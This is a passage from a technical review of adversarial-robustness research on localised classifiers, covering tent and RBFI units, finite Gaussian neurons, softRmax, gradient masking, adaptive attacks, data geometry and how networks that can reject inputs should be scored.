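| Tents, decay 0.003 | 86.04 | 84.58 | 83.27 | 83.59 | 24.13 | 82.66 | 84.52 |
| Tents, decay 0.004 | 85.27 | 83.62 | 84.63 | 83.41 | 23.65 | 82.48 | 83.86 |

With decay 0.004, PGD lowered accuracy by only 0.64 points from its clean level. FGSM lowered it slightly more, and both attacks were slightly more effective when transferred than in their white-box versions. These gaps are much smaller than on MNIST, but a perturbation of eight grey levels may also transfer less well.

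The Carlini-Wagner result is more informative. The attack left 23.65% of the images correctly classified, while DeepFool, which also had no limit on the change to a pixel, left 83.41%. Most images that survived DeepFool therefore had adversarial examples at some distance that DeepFool failed to find. These figures don't show how many of those examples lie within 0.032. Rozsa and Boult observed that the Carlini-Wagner perturbations on tents were stronger and quite visible, which they regarded as a further sign of robustness. It could also mean that the attack missed smaller perturbations that cross the decision boundary.

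Rozsa and Boult did not test for masking, so it is an inference from these tables. Whether or not masking explains the weak white-box attacks, the best tent network fails on at least 26.1% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3, so its robust accuracy is at most 73.90%.

### Units that depend on one pixel at a time

de Alfaro's modified Gaussian units, called RBFI units, come with a more precise argument for robustness. The "I" stands for infinity norm, another name for the maximum-change distance. The output of a unit is

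exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²)

where w is the centre and uᵢ determines how strongly the unit depends on pixel i. Because only the largest scaled difference counts, small changes to many pixels cannot add up.

de Alfaro defines a unit's sensitivity as the greatest change in its output per unit of ε, for very small ε. For an active ReLU this is the sum of the weights' sizes, or 39.2 for 784 weights of size 0.05. For an RBFI unit, let t be the largest scaled difference and u the factor of the pixel that produces it. The output is exp(−t²), and its slope with respect to the pixel has size 2ut · exp(−t²). This is greatest at t = 1/√2, where it equals √(2/e) · u, or about 0.86u. The unit's sensitivity is therefore √(2/e) times its largest factor.

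The technical report gives (2/e) · u² instead, which cannot be right. Measuring pixels in units half as large would halve u and should also halve the slope, but the printed expression falls to a quarter. With u = 3, the upper limit in the main experiments, the correct sensitivity is 2.57, but the printed formula gives 6.62.

The slip probably affects only the text, because multiplying the correct limit over four layers gives 2.57⁴, or about 43.8, close to the bound of 43.72 that de Alfaro reports for the trained four-layer network. The printed formula would allow values up to about 1,900. With either formula, the sensitivity of a single unit does not grow with the number of inputs. For an ordinary Gaussian unit with the same factor on every input, it grows with the square root of that number, reaching 72 with u = 3 and 784 inputs.

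A network can be sensitive even when each of its units has low sensitivity. A bound of 43.72 allows the output to change by about 13 when ε is 0.3, but the output always lies between 0 and 1, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible change. de Alfaro acknowledges that such bounds are of little use for comparing architectures. ReLU networks trained to have bounds in the hundreds still failed against FGSM.

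Even a single unit's output can change a lot within ε = 0.3. If an image sits exactly at the centre, moving one pixel with u = 3 by 0.3 lowers the output from 1 to 0.44. Raising the output of a unit whose centre is far from the image is harder, because the attack has to bring every pixel with a large scaled difference closer to the centre. Some of de Alfaro's layers use one minus this expression instead, which makes their units' outputs easier to raise than to lower.

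### Substitute gradients in training and attack

de Alfaro trained RBFI networks with substitutes for two of the true derivatives. Let z be the squared scaled difference, so that the unit's output is exp(−z). The true derivative is −exp(−z), and the substitute is −1/√(1 + z). At z = 9 the true derivative has a size of 0.0001 and the substitute 0.32, about 2,600 times as large. A second substitute passes some of the gradient to pixels whose scaled differences come close to the maximum, instead of only to the largest. The network's output stays the same, because the substitutes replace only the slopes.

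The resulting network had four layers, with 512, 512, 512 and 10 units. De Alfaro compared it on MNIST with ReLU and sigmoid networks of the same size, using ε = 0.3. Iterated FGSM took ten steps. The PGD test covered 5,000 test images and one trained network of each kind, with 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. The noise test mixed each image with random pixels. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

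| Network | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62 | 1.98 | 0.06 | 67.40 | 79.36 |
| Sigmoid | 96.88 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 38.78 | 56.57 |
| RBFI | 96.96 | 94.90 | 93.27 | 93.32 | 96.23 |

The PGD result is weak evidence that the RBFI network is robust, even though the network appears to withstand every attack. PGD left the ReLU network with 67.40% accuracy, while FGSM reduced it to 1.98% at the same ε, so PGD failed on about two thirds of the images even on a network known to be vulnerable. de Alfaro attributes this weakness to PGD following the gradient itself, which mostly changes the pixels with the steepest slopes, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount. The standard version of PGD uses the sign of the gradient at every step and does not have this problem.

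That leaves iterated FGSM as the strongest test. It beat one-step FGSM by 1.63 points on the RBFI network, as expected of an iterated attack. At ε = 0.3, both versions of FGSM were better adversaries than noise. De Alfaro writes the opposite, which may be true at other perturbation sizes.

The technical report does not specify whether the attacks used the true derivatives or the substitutes. The experiments used PyTorch, and de Alfaro built the substitutes into the functions that PyTorch uses whenever it computes a gradient. The attacks therefore probably used the substitutes, unless the attack code bypassed those functions.

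Using substitute derivatives could have made the attacks stronger or weaker. Athalye and colleagues recommend them for attacking networks whose true gradients are useless, and a slope that fades slowly might guide an attack across regions where the true slope vanishes. But de Alfaro chose these substitutes because they helped training, and they could misdirect an attack close to the image, where the true gradient may be the better guide. Running the attacks with both the substitute and the true derivatives would show which are stronger. Adversarial images computed on the ReLU network would provide a check that depends on neither, but none of the tests in the technical report used images transferred from another network.

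### Finite Gaussian neurons on speech

Grezes did run a stronger form of PGD on the networks that recognise spoken words. The data were more than 100,000 recordings of 30 words. The baseline was an ordinary convolutional network trained for 21 passes over the data. Grezes converted it to finite Gaussian neurons and tested three versions, which had no further training, one more pass and 21 more passes. A fourth localised network had finite Gaussian neurons from the start. All five networks classified between 84% and 86% of the test recordings correctly. As on MNIST, an attack counted as successful only if it produced a confident wrong label.

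The Carlini-Wagner attack, with a limit on the Euclidean distance, succeeded less often against three of the localised networks than against the baseline. The exception was the network retrained for 21 passes, which had made almost no confident predictions on white noise. Grezes found this perplexing. One might have expected the most tightly localised converted network to resist best.

When the attack failed, it was generally not because the network rejected the input, which is what the designer had hoped for. The converted network and the one retrained for a single pass had the fewest successful attacks and the highest confidence on the attacked recordings, and they mostly kept the correct label. The Gaussian factor may have made the search less effective, but there is little sign that it pushed the attacked recordings out of the active region.

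With up to 50 steps of size ε/30, PGD fooled all four localised networks as reliably as it fooled the baseline. The converted network without retraining and the one with 21 extra passes gave the highest possible confidence to the wrong words, so a rejection threshold would not have caught those errors.

These results are the most direct evidence against the fourth premise for finite Gaussian neurons. With the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, three of the four networks would have looked more robust than the baseline. The two attacks measured distance differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but PGD found many confident adversarial examples for these networks.

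The speech results do not show that PGD would defeat the long-retrained MNIST network, which rejected digits after a change of one grey level. Grezes used FGSM on the digits and the two stronger attacks on speech, so the data, the architecture and the attack all differed. Each network also came from a single training run. Grezes still suggests more broadly, based on the speech results, that changing the neuron alone will not be enough to protect a network.

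### Bounding the output instead of the units

A network can also have a bounded response if only its last step changes. Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, replace the softmax with a function they call softRmax:

pₖ = (1/‖z − eₖ‖²) / Σⱼ (1/‖z − eⱼ‖²)

Here z is the list of raw outputs, and eₖ, the ideal list for class k, has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The probability of class k depends on how close z is to eₖ. If nine of ten raw outputs are zero and the tenth is 1, z matches the tenth class's ideal list and that class gets a probability of 100%. If the tenth output is 2, the probability falls to 36%, and if it is 10, to 12%, where the softmax would give 99.96%. Extreme raw outputs lead to near-equal probabilities, much as distant inputs do in a network of Gaussian units. The class with the largest raw output always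 gets the highest probability, so replacing the softmax with this function in a trained network, or the reverse, would not change any predicted label.

Wang and Loog attribute the robustness partly to a wider margin between classes and argue that it does not come from hidden gradients. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, Ingendaa (2024) repeated their experiments and added new ones. Loog supervised the thesis, so it is not fully independent. The table compares the two studies' accuracies in per cent. The ten-step attack is an iterated version of FGSM.

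| Test | Softmax, 2022 | SoftRmax, 2022 | Softmax, 2024 | SoftRmax, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 0.41 | 49.30 | 82.23 | 88.41 |
| MNIST, ten steps, ε = 0.3 | 0.02 | 33.94 | 43.77 | 12.21 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.62 | 49.93 | 25.57 | 59.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ten steps, ε = 0.1 | 10.39 | 44.25 | 6.32 | 50.97 |

The advantage of softRmax over the softmax persisted on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it shrank under FGSM, and under the ten-step attack softRmax did much worse than the softmax. The MNIST baselines differ so much between the studies that only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

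Ingendaa then raised the number of attack steps on CIFAR-10 from ten to 50. Accuracy fell to 26.28% with softRmax and 0.57% with the softmax, and Ingendaa took this as strong evidence against masking. But the extra steps halved softRmax's accuracy, so ten had not been enough, and 50 may not have been either.

Transferred attacks give more reason to doubt softRmax's robustness. Ingendaa used a version of FGSM that aims for a chosen wrong class, with ε = 0.3 on CIFAR-10. With the attacked network's own gradients, accuracy was 50.57% for softRmax and 12.30% for the softmax. With gradients from a substitute network, it was 41.18% for softRmax and 44.09% for the softmax. SoftRmax lost its advantage, and the attack on it worked better without its gradients than with them.

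The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, supported the same conclusion. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. On MNIST, the mean squared change it needed was 38% smaller for softRmax than for the softmax. DeepFool, which follows gradients, had needed a change more than twice as large for softRmax as for the softmax. The Boundary Attack took about 50,000 steps per image and covered only 500 images, so its results are noisier, but they do not support the idea that softRmax has a wider margin.

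Ingendaa concludes that softRmax helps against white-box attacks but not clearly against others, yet doubts that gradient masking is the cause. At least on CIFAR-10, the results support masking more than Ingendaa accepts, because a wider margin should also have helped against transferred adversarial images.

### Attacks built for a particular defence

If a unit's slope is the problem, an attacker can replace it, using what Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the real network forwards to obtain its outputs, but computes the gradient with the troublesome part swapped for a similar function that has a usable slope. This gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more steps. The real network still has to misclassify the final image, so a bad substitute can make the attack fail but cannot produce a false success.

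The substitute for a tent could be a wider tent or a smooth bump that keeps a small slope outside the interval. A finite Gaussian neuron could be replaced by the same neuron with a larger σ. For the converted network, the natural substitute is the ordinary network it was made from. An attacker could also narrow the units in stages, starting each search from the adversarial image found for the previous, slightly wider units.

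Kolmogorov-Arnold networks can also hide gradients. Their usual base function has a slope of about 1 for large positive values, so an attack still has a gradient to follow when such a value falls outside the spline grid. Without the base function, the slope beyond the outermost spline is exactly zero. Removing the base function could therefore raise accuracy under PGD by masking the gradient, without making the network more robust. A fair comparison would also test the network without the base function on adversarial images computed on the version that has it.

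Masking can be severe even in a network of ordinary units. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of a trained image classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on attacked images, for at most one pass through the data and with tiny weight updates. Every part was differentiable, and the front end included a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients pass through. Yet PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few per cent, but a version of the substitution attack succeeded on nearly every image.

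Attacks that don't use gradients could partly get around this masking, so Boytsov and colleagues combined three such networks and randomly picked one to answer each query. They tested the combination with AutoAttack, a widely used package of several gradient attacks and one random search. The random search presumably struggled because it compares the loss before and after a change to the input, and the loss also changed whenever a different network answered.

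On CIFAR-10, with classifiers trained on attacked images, the combination kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 18.2%. With ordinary classifiers behind the front ends, accuracy under the adaptive attack was close to zero. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness and suggests a version for such networks, but that version contains only gradient attacks, which masking defeats.

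## Whether adversarial examples lie far from the training data

A localised network can reject an adversarial example only if the example lies outside the network's support, the region of inputs where its units respond. The defence therefore assumes that adversarial examples lie away from the training data, even though each one is a real image that has been changed only slightly. Whether this assumption holds depends on which images count as the relevant data and how one measures the distance to them.

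### Conditions that would rule out adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a classifier has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. First, it classifies every training image, and every version of that image altered in a way that doesn't affect its label, correctly and with complete certainty. Second, it is uncertain about everything outside the immediate surroundings of those images.

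To prove this, suppose a prediction counts as confident when its probability is above 90%. The classifier gives each training image a probability of 100% for the correct class, and its output changes continuously, so every training image has a ball around it in which the probability stays above 90%. By the second condition, no class reaches 90% outside these balls. An input inside a ball therefore gets the same label as the training image at the centre, and an input outside all the balls gets no confident label.

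A network that rejected everything except exact copies of its training images would also have no adversarial examples, but it would be useless. The first condition rules out such a network. Gal and Smith illustrate this condition with two classes that form the surfaces of two concentric spheres. If a classifier ignores rotation, it needs only one training point per sphere, because every other point on the sphere is a rotated copy. Without this property, it would reject almost every new point.

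Gal and Smith include radial basis networks among the models that can meet the second condition, as long as their predictions become uniform quickly enough. The proof relies mostly on this condition, which comes close to assuming the result. It requires a network to stop making confident predictions before its labels become wrong, but gives no method for building such a network. Gal and Smith stress that they did not prove one exists.

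Real networks fully meet neither condition. Nobody can list all the ways of altering a handwritten 3 that leave it a 3, so a network will always fail to account for some of them and may reject genuine digits. Gal and Smith regard the second condition as the main difficulty, because the uncertainty of practical Bayesian networks does not rise fast enough. With Monte Carlo dropout, they found "holes" far from the training digits where the sampled networks gave similar predictions. A gradient-free search for such holes produced meaningless images that the network classified with over 90% confidence in 76% of attempts, although they tried only 15 images.

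They found no such holes with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. To test the premise that adversarial examples lie far from the training data, they generated artificial digits from a model with two adjustable numbers, which let them calculate how probable each image was. Attacks on an ordinary network made the images less probable even while they still looked like the originals. This agrees with the premise, but the artificial digits lie on a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions, so almost any change to the pixels, including harmless noise, would take an image off that surface.

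An iterated attack with ε = 0.1 changed the label of 14% of these images for the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network and 52% for an ordinary one. At ε = 0.2, the figures were 32% and 97%. The attack drew a new network for every gradient, which may have made it less effective. When Feng and colleagues later attacked the averaged prediction on real MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, the accuracy of a network trained with the same sampling method fell below 1%. So even the best available approximation did not provide the protection guaranteed by the theorem.

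### Far from which images?

Rozsa and Boult count a perturbed 3 that the network labels as an 8 as far from the data, because it is far from the training 8s. However, their formal definition of open space includes only points beyond a set distance from every training sample, regardless of class. A perturbed image close to a training 3 is therefore not in open space, whatever label the network gives it. Their argument works only if each class has a separate region, so that the units supporting 8 stay inactive unless there are training 8s nearby.

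Measurements of pixel distance support this version of the premise. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, used the maximum-change distance to find the nearest image of a different class for every image in four collections. The table gives the smallest distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of the classes in ImageNet, a large image collection.

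| Collection | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the separation between classes holds only after removing a few duplicated or very noisy training images. On MNIST, a test image perturbed by an attack with ε = 0.3 is still at least 0.512 from every training image of another class, and at most 0.3 from the original test image.

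Yang and colleagues also proved that such a separation makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. Suppose the smallest distance between two classes is 2r, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A real image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After each pixel changes by at most r, the image is still within r of its own class and at least r from any other, so no other class is closer. For the MNIST training images, r is about 0.37.

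The proof measures the distance to every possible member of a class. A real network has only its training images, and a new image can be far from all those in its own class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that this can happen even when the classes are separated, and calls data misaligned when an image is closer to an image from another class than to any from its own.

Maximum-change distance is an especially poor way to recognise new handwriting. If one pixel is black in a new 3 and white in a training 3, the two images are a distance of 1 apart, however similar they look. Balls with a radius of 0.37 around the training images would exclude the new digit. Increasing the radius to 1 would include it, along with every other image with pixels between 0 and 1.

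Class separation alone does not determine robustness either. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared three versions of MNIST, two of them rescaled so that all three had the same distance between classes (7.12). Robust accuracy was 91.3% for networks trained on a smoothed version, and 94.6% and 98.6% for those trained on the other two.

### How far an attack moves an image

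Changing each of an image's n values by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of ε√n. For MNIST with ε = 0.3, this is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so ε = 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74.

These distances are upper limits. If half the steps on an MNIST image have no effect because the pixels are already at the end of their range, the distance falls from 8.4 to 5.9. An attacker may also need a much smaller perturbation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) searched for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that fools an ordinary network, and found an average of 1.00 on MNIST and 0.21 on CIFAR-10.

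Suppose a network's support consists of balls of radius 5 around its training images. A new digit that is √20 ≈ 4.5 from the nearest training image lies inside that image's ball. If an attack moves the digit by 1.00 at right angles to the line between the two images, the distance rises only to √(20 + 1) ≈ 4.6. A perturbation in this direction would have to be longer than √(25 − 20) ≈ 2.2 to move the digit out of the ball. The full step of 8.4 would end 9.5 from the training image, well outside the ball.

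These balls would therefore reject the largest perturbation but accept one of the size that typically makes an ordinary network misclassify. Grezes's converted network showed the same pattern, with errors at small ε and rejection at large ε. The example shows that rejection at ε = 0.3 can occur even when there are adversarial examples inside the support, but it does not prove that the converted network failed for this reason.

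The balls offer even less protection for photographs. If a new CIFAR-10 photograph differs from the nearest training photograph by 0.15 in every value, the two are 8.3 apart. A perturbation of 1.74 at right angles to the line between them increases this distance by about 2%, to 8.5. An attacker who knew the training images could also move the photograph slightly towards the nearest one, so that the distance did not increase.

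*OTAD* (2024) presents a defence based on distances between images, and says this approach is appealing because adversarial noise is small compared with the distances between data points. This difference in scale is a drawback for a defence that relies on rejection, because the balls have to span the larger distances. *OTAD* also notes that images close in Euclidean distance may not be similar in meaning, and describes finding a distance that can tell data from noise as an open problem.

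The Euclidean distance between classes limits how wide the balls can be. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) studied this limit using 2,000 images from each of two classes. If, for example, a 3 and a 7 are no more than 2β apart, an attacker who can move each by β can turn them into the same image, and no classifier can then label both correctly. Counting the pairs an attacker could merge gives a minimum error rate for any classifier.

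The researchers also trained networks on attacked images with increasing values of β. Training failed above 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, although the theoretical minimum error was still lower than the trained networks' error. These thresholds are limits of one training method and don't measure class separation. The researchers found that CIFAR-10 classes were better separated than MNIST classes, even though training failed at a smaller β on CIFAR-10.

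### Support that is thin in the direction of the attack

The support could be wide in the directions in which handwriting normally varies and thin in all others, instead of consisting of balls. An ellipsoid with a half-width of 5 in the wide directions and 0.5 in the thin ones would accept the new digit 4.5 away and reject it after a perturbation of 1.00 in a thin direction. Grezes's version of the finite Gaussian neuron with a full matrix of widths could take this shape, but the network would have to learn which directions should be wide.

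In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) give some reason to think that thin support would work. They model real inputs as points on a surface, often called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They trained ordinary networks to separate two concentric circles embedded in spaces with up to 500 extra dimensions. At least 88% of the FGSM perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the surface, and nearly all were within 20 degrees.

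Training did little to constrain how these networks behaved in directions that never varied in the data, so the attacks exploited those directions. If a localised network rejected every movement perpendicular to the surface, an attack designed for that network would do better to move along the surface. A network with thin support could also reject harmless noise. Random changes averaging five grey levels per pixel move an MNIST image by about 0.02 × 28 = 0.56, which is more than the ellipsoid's half-width in the thin directions.

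### How many balls it takes to cover the neighbourhood of the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also calculated how many training points are needed for balls around them to cover every possible perturbed input. The inputs within a given distance of the surface form a tube around it, which has as many dimensions as the full space even if the surface has only two.

In a space of 784 dimensions, a grid of 15 × 15 = 225 balls of radius 1 covers a flat square with sides of length 20. According to their formula, covering the tube of radius 1 around the square takes at least 400 × 784/(2π), or about 50,000, balls of the same size, over 200 times as many. If the surface had ten dimensions instead of two, the tube would take at least 300 million times as many balls as the surface.

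This result was an argument against relying on adversarial training, which teaches a network the correct labels for attacked versions of its training images. Such training guarantees correct labels only near those images, a region that covers almost none of the tube. The same result looks encouraging for a network that rejects everything outside the balls, since almost all of the tube lies outside them.

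But the tube's volume is a poor measure of what an attacker can do. In many dimensions, most of that volume lies near the tube's outer edge, whereas an attacker needs only one accepted point where the network is wrong. If a real input is 0.5 from the nearest training point, an attacker can move it perpendicular to the surface by up to √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 before it leaves the ball of radius 1 around that point. Only inputs in the largest gaps between training points would leave the ball immediately. Adding more training points without shrinking the balls would fill these gaps and give the attacker more room.

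Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead favour the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input to the class of the closest training point, however far away it is. They proved that, for two parallel flat surfaces with k dimensions, guaranteeing correct labels throughout the tube can take at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points with balls as with nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer points because its regions extend far from the data in directions perpendicular to the surfaces. A localised network is designed to cut off these regions, so it must reject many perturbed images that a nearest-neighbour classifier would label correctly.

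In a test with two parallel planes, networks trained on attacked images still had adversarial examples within the distance used in training. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less so than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

On MNIST with ε = 0.5, a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled 78% of attacked images correctly, while the accuracy of a network trained on attacked images fell to zero. However, the attack had targeted the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours also succeeded against that classifier, and the altered images began to look like digits from the wrong class. In one case, most people would have seen an 8, but the network still gave the original label, 0, with 91% confidence.

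### Random noise and handwritten letters

Grezes also tested the premise with images that contained no digits. Some had random pixel values, and others were MNIST digits with their pixels shuffled. The ordinary network gave a digit more than 50% confidence on most of these images. The converted finite Gaussian network did so less often, and after one more pass through the training data, its output was zero for almost all of them.

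The same networks did much worse on handwritten letters. The briefly retrained network rejected some, but otherwise it and the converted network behaved much like the ordinary one, classifying many letters as digits. All three confidently labelled the letter O as 0, which is understandable, but they also accepted letters with no such resemblance to a digit. Grezes concludes that the active region is not simply the area close to the training images. A region wide enough to include new digits also includes other natural handwriting.

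Noise was the easier test partly because noise images lie farther from the digits than adversarial examples do. If the random pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a noise image is about √(784/3) = 16 from any black-and-white digit. A shuffled digit has the right number of bright pixels but is typically about 12 from an unrelated digit, given the average spread of MNIST pixel values. Both distances are greater than an attack with ε = 0.3 can move an image, and more than ten times the 1.00 that is enough, on average, to fool an ordinary network. A network could therefore reject every image more than 10 from the training data and still accept most small adversarial perturbations.

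Bringing the noise closer to real digits would not solve the problem, because random changes are much less likely to alter a network's label than changes chosen to do so. In Gal and Smith's test on artificial digits, random noise with ε = 0.2 changed the ordinary network's label for 3% of images, while the attack of the same size changed it for 97%.

Testing more noise images would not help much either. If a network rejected all of 10,000 random images, we could be fairly sure it accepted less than about 0.03% of such images. But an attacker does not pick images at random, and every adversarial example could be in that small fraction.

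Letters are a more informative test because, like digits, they have continuous pen strokes and mostly black backgrounds. The retrained network accepted them, so its support extends well beyond digits in the directions in which handwriting varies. An attack that bends or extends a stroke could therefore stay within the support. The letters were not adversarial examples, so this test does not show how small such a change could be. The network that rejected digits after a change of one grey level may have had much thinner support, but Grezes did not test it on letters.

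### Adversarial examples among genuine inputs

Some adversarial examples may be as typical of the data as the images they come from. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied this possibility with two concentric spheres, where it is easy to tell whether a point is genuine. According to Gal and Smith, the researchers trained a network on 50 million random points, then attacked it by moving points only along their own sphere, and still found errors. Every attacked point was a valid member of its class, so a localised network could reject it only by also rejecting genuine data.

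Gilmer and colleagues proved that, on these spheres, the error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error for any classifier. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√500 = 0.045 from zero, so most points lie close to the equator. For a given error rate, the average distance to an error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole. A cap covering 1% of the sphere starts only about 0.10 above the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would increase the typical distance to an error to only about 0.21.

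Gal and Smith do not think this contradicts their theorem. A network that ignored rotation would classify every point on each sphere correctly, leaving no errors for an attack to find. They conclude that once a model has captured the relevant properties of its data, adversarial examples must lie in regions with little data. The premise therefore depends on the network having captured those properties, which an ordinary network trained on photographs may not have done.

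The spheres also show that equal balls can fail badly when there are too few training points. The smaller sphere has a radius of 1 and the larger a radius of 1.3, so the classes are 0.3 apart. Even with 25 million random training points on each sphere, a new point on the smaller sphere is about 1.2 from the nearest training point of its own class. To accept it, a ball would need a radius about four times the gap between the classes.

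Nearest neighbours would not solve this problem. A new point on the larger sphere is about 1.6 from the nearest training point of its own class but only about 1.4 from one on the smaller sphere, so the rule would usually choose the wrong class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's favourable results for nearest neighbours depend on much denser sampling. They describe the spheres experiment as under-sampled and argue that adversarial examples can exist off the surface even when a network classifies every point on it correctly. A localised network might reject those examples, but it would still have to classify the genuine points correctly.

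It is harder to say how common such examples are among real images, because nobody can exactly describe the surface that contains all handwritten digits. The altered digits that nearest neighbours misclassified came to resemble the wrong class, so some of them may have crossed into the region of genuine 8s. The network's new label for those images could then be right, and they would no longer be adversarial examples.

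### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

An image can be far from the training data in pixel space but close to it in the features that a localised unit receives. A network that learns only to tell its known classes apart may discard the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar image from the training data. Researchers call this failure feature collapse.

For example, a network could separate 0s from 1s by measuring only their width. The letter M might then produce exactly the same feature as a 0, and a localised unit centred on the 0s would accept both. Narrowing the unit would not help, because the two features are the same distance from its centre. Collapse could explain why Barbu and Mou's compact support layer barely improved the detection of house numbers by a network trained on animals and vehicles, although their results don't show where the house numbers' features fell.

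Collapse also makes Gal and Smith's two conditions hard to satisfy together. To accept new handwriting, a network must ignore differences that do not affect the label, but if it ignores too many, it can no longer detect unfamiliar inputs. Gal and Smith mention nearest neighbours in feature space as a way to accept more genuine inputs, but warn that a single distance threshold may not suit every part of that space.

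An attacker can design a perturbation to produce feature values that are common in the training data. In the earlier example of a unit with 784 inputs, an attack with ε = 0.1 raised the weighted sum from −2 to 1.92. If 3s typically gave a sum of −2 and 8s a sum of 2, a narrow localised unit centred at 2 would respond to the attacked 3 as it would to an 8, although the image's pixels would still be far from those of any real 8. Rozsa and Boult's argument would then be correct about the pixels but wrong about the weighted sum, which determines whether the unit responds.

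Rozsa and Boult present some evidence that attacks push features to unusual values. In an ordinary MNIST network, PGD increased the size of the weighted sums entering the top two activation layers. But an ordinary unit responds more strongly as its sum grows, so extreme sums can help an attack on such a network. With tents, whose response falls again beyond the peak, the sums for clean and attacked images were much more alike. Rozsa and Boult take this as support for their hypothesis. The sums may have changed little because many of the attacks failed, but nothing in these results suggests that the tents worked by pushing attacked images outside their active intervals.

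## Why rejecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as robustness

Suppose every adversarial example fell outside a localised network's active region. Under the third premise, a zero output is a successful defence, so the network would count as safe. But it would no longer recognise images that it recognised before the attack. Depending on how researchers score rejections, the same results can rate very well or very badly.

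### Three scores for a network that can reject

Ordinary robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, so a rejection counts as a failure. The error among accepted inputs ignores rejections, because it is the number of wrong labels divided by the number of inputs the network labels.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a score referred to here as robust accuracy with rejection. The network succeeds on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every allowed perturbation, either labels the perturbed image correctly or rejects it. Rejecting an original counts as a failure, so a network cannot score well by rejecting everything.

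Take an invented set of 100 images and an attacker who tries to cause a wrong label and, if that proves impossible, a rejection.

| Images | Original | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | correct | correct |
| 60 | correct | rejected |
| 15 | correct | wrong class |
| 3 | rejected | rejected |
| 2 | wrong class | wrong class |

Ordinary robust accuracy is 20%. Robust accuracy with rejection is 80%, because the 60 images that the network rejects only after the attack now count as successes. The network accepts 37 attacked images and mislabels 17 of them, so the error among accepted inputs is 46%.

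That last figure depends heavily on what the attacker does with images it can't get the network to mislabel. If the attacker left the 60 images alone, the network would accept 97 images and mislabel 17, an error of only 18%. A network that rejected all the attacked images except one, which it labelled correctly, would have an error of zero. The error among accepted inputs therefore means little without the number of rejections.

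The long-retrained finite Gaussian network is an extreme case. Its accuracy on original digits was at least 97%, but under FGSM its outputs were all zero at every non-zero ε that Grezes tested, the smallest being one grey level. Ordinary robust accuracy was therefore 0%, if ten equal outputs count as no answer. Robust accuracy with rejection was about 97% against FGSM, though a stronger attack might lower it. The error rate among accepted perturbed inputs is undefined because the network accepted none.

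FGSM found a harmful perturbation for every image, which proves that ordinary robust accuracy is zero. But the 97% is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack might find perturbed digits that the network accepts and mislabels.

### When forcing a rejection is the attack

Rejecting an input does little harm if something else can easily take over. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) give the example of a self-driving car that is only 55% confident that a traffic light is green, in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*. The car should stop, so they worry less about attacks that make it uncertain than about one that turns 99% confidence in red into 99% confidence in green. But someone who wants to block a junction only has to make the car uncertain at every green light.

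A sorting machine that normally rejects 2% of 10,000 letters a day leaves 200 for a clerk to read. An attacker who can make it reject every letter can shut down automatic sorting without causing any wrong labels. If a malware scanner blocks files it can't classify, an attacker can use rejection to stop legitimate invoices. If it lets unclassified files through, getting malware rejected has the same effect as getting it labelled safe.

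One way to account for this is to give each wrong label a penalty of 1 and each rejection a penalty of r. In the invented set, the total penalty after the attack is 17 + 63r. This is 17 if rejections do no harm (r = 0) and 80 if a rejection is as bad as an error (r = 1). Ordinary robust accuracy also counts 80 failures, while robust accuracy with rejection counts 20, which are the 17 errors and the three rejected originals. Neither accuracy score is right for every use, and a designer who reports only one has made an assumption about r.

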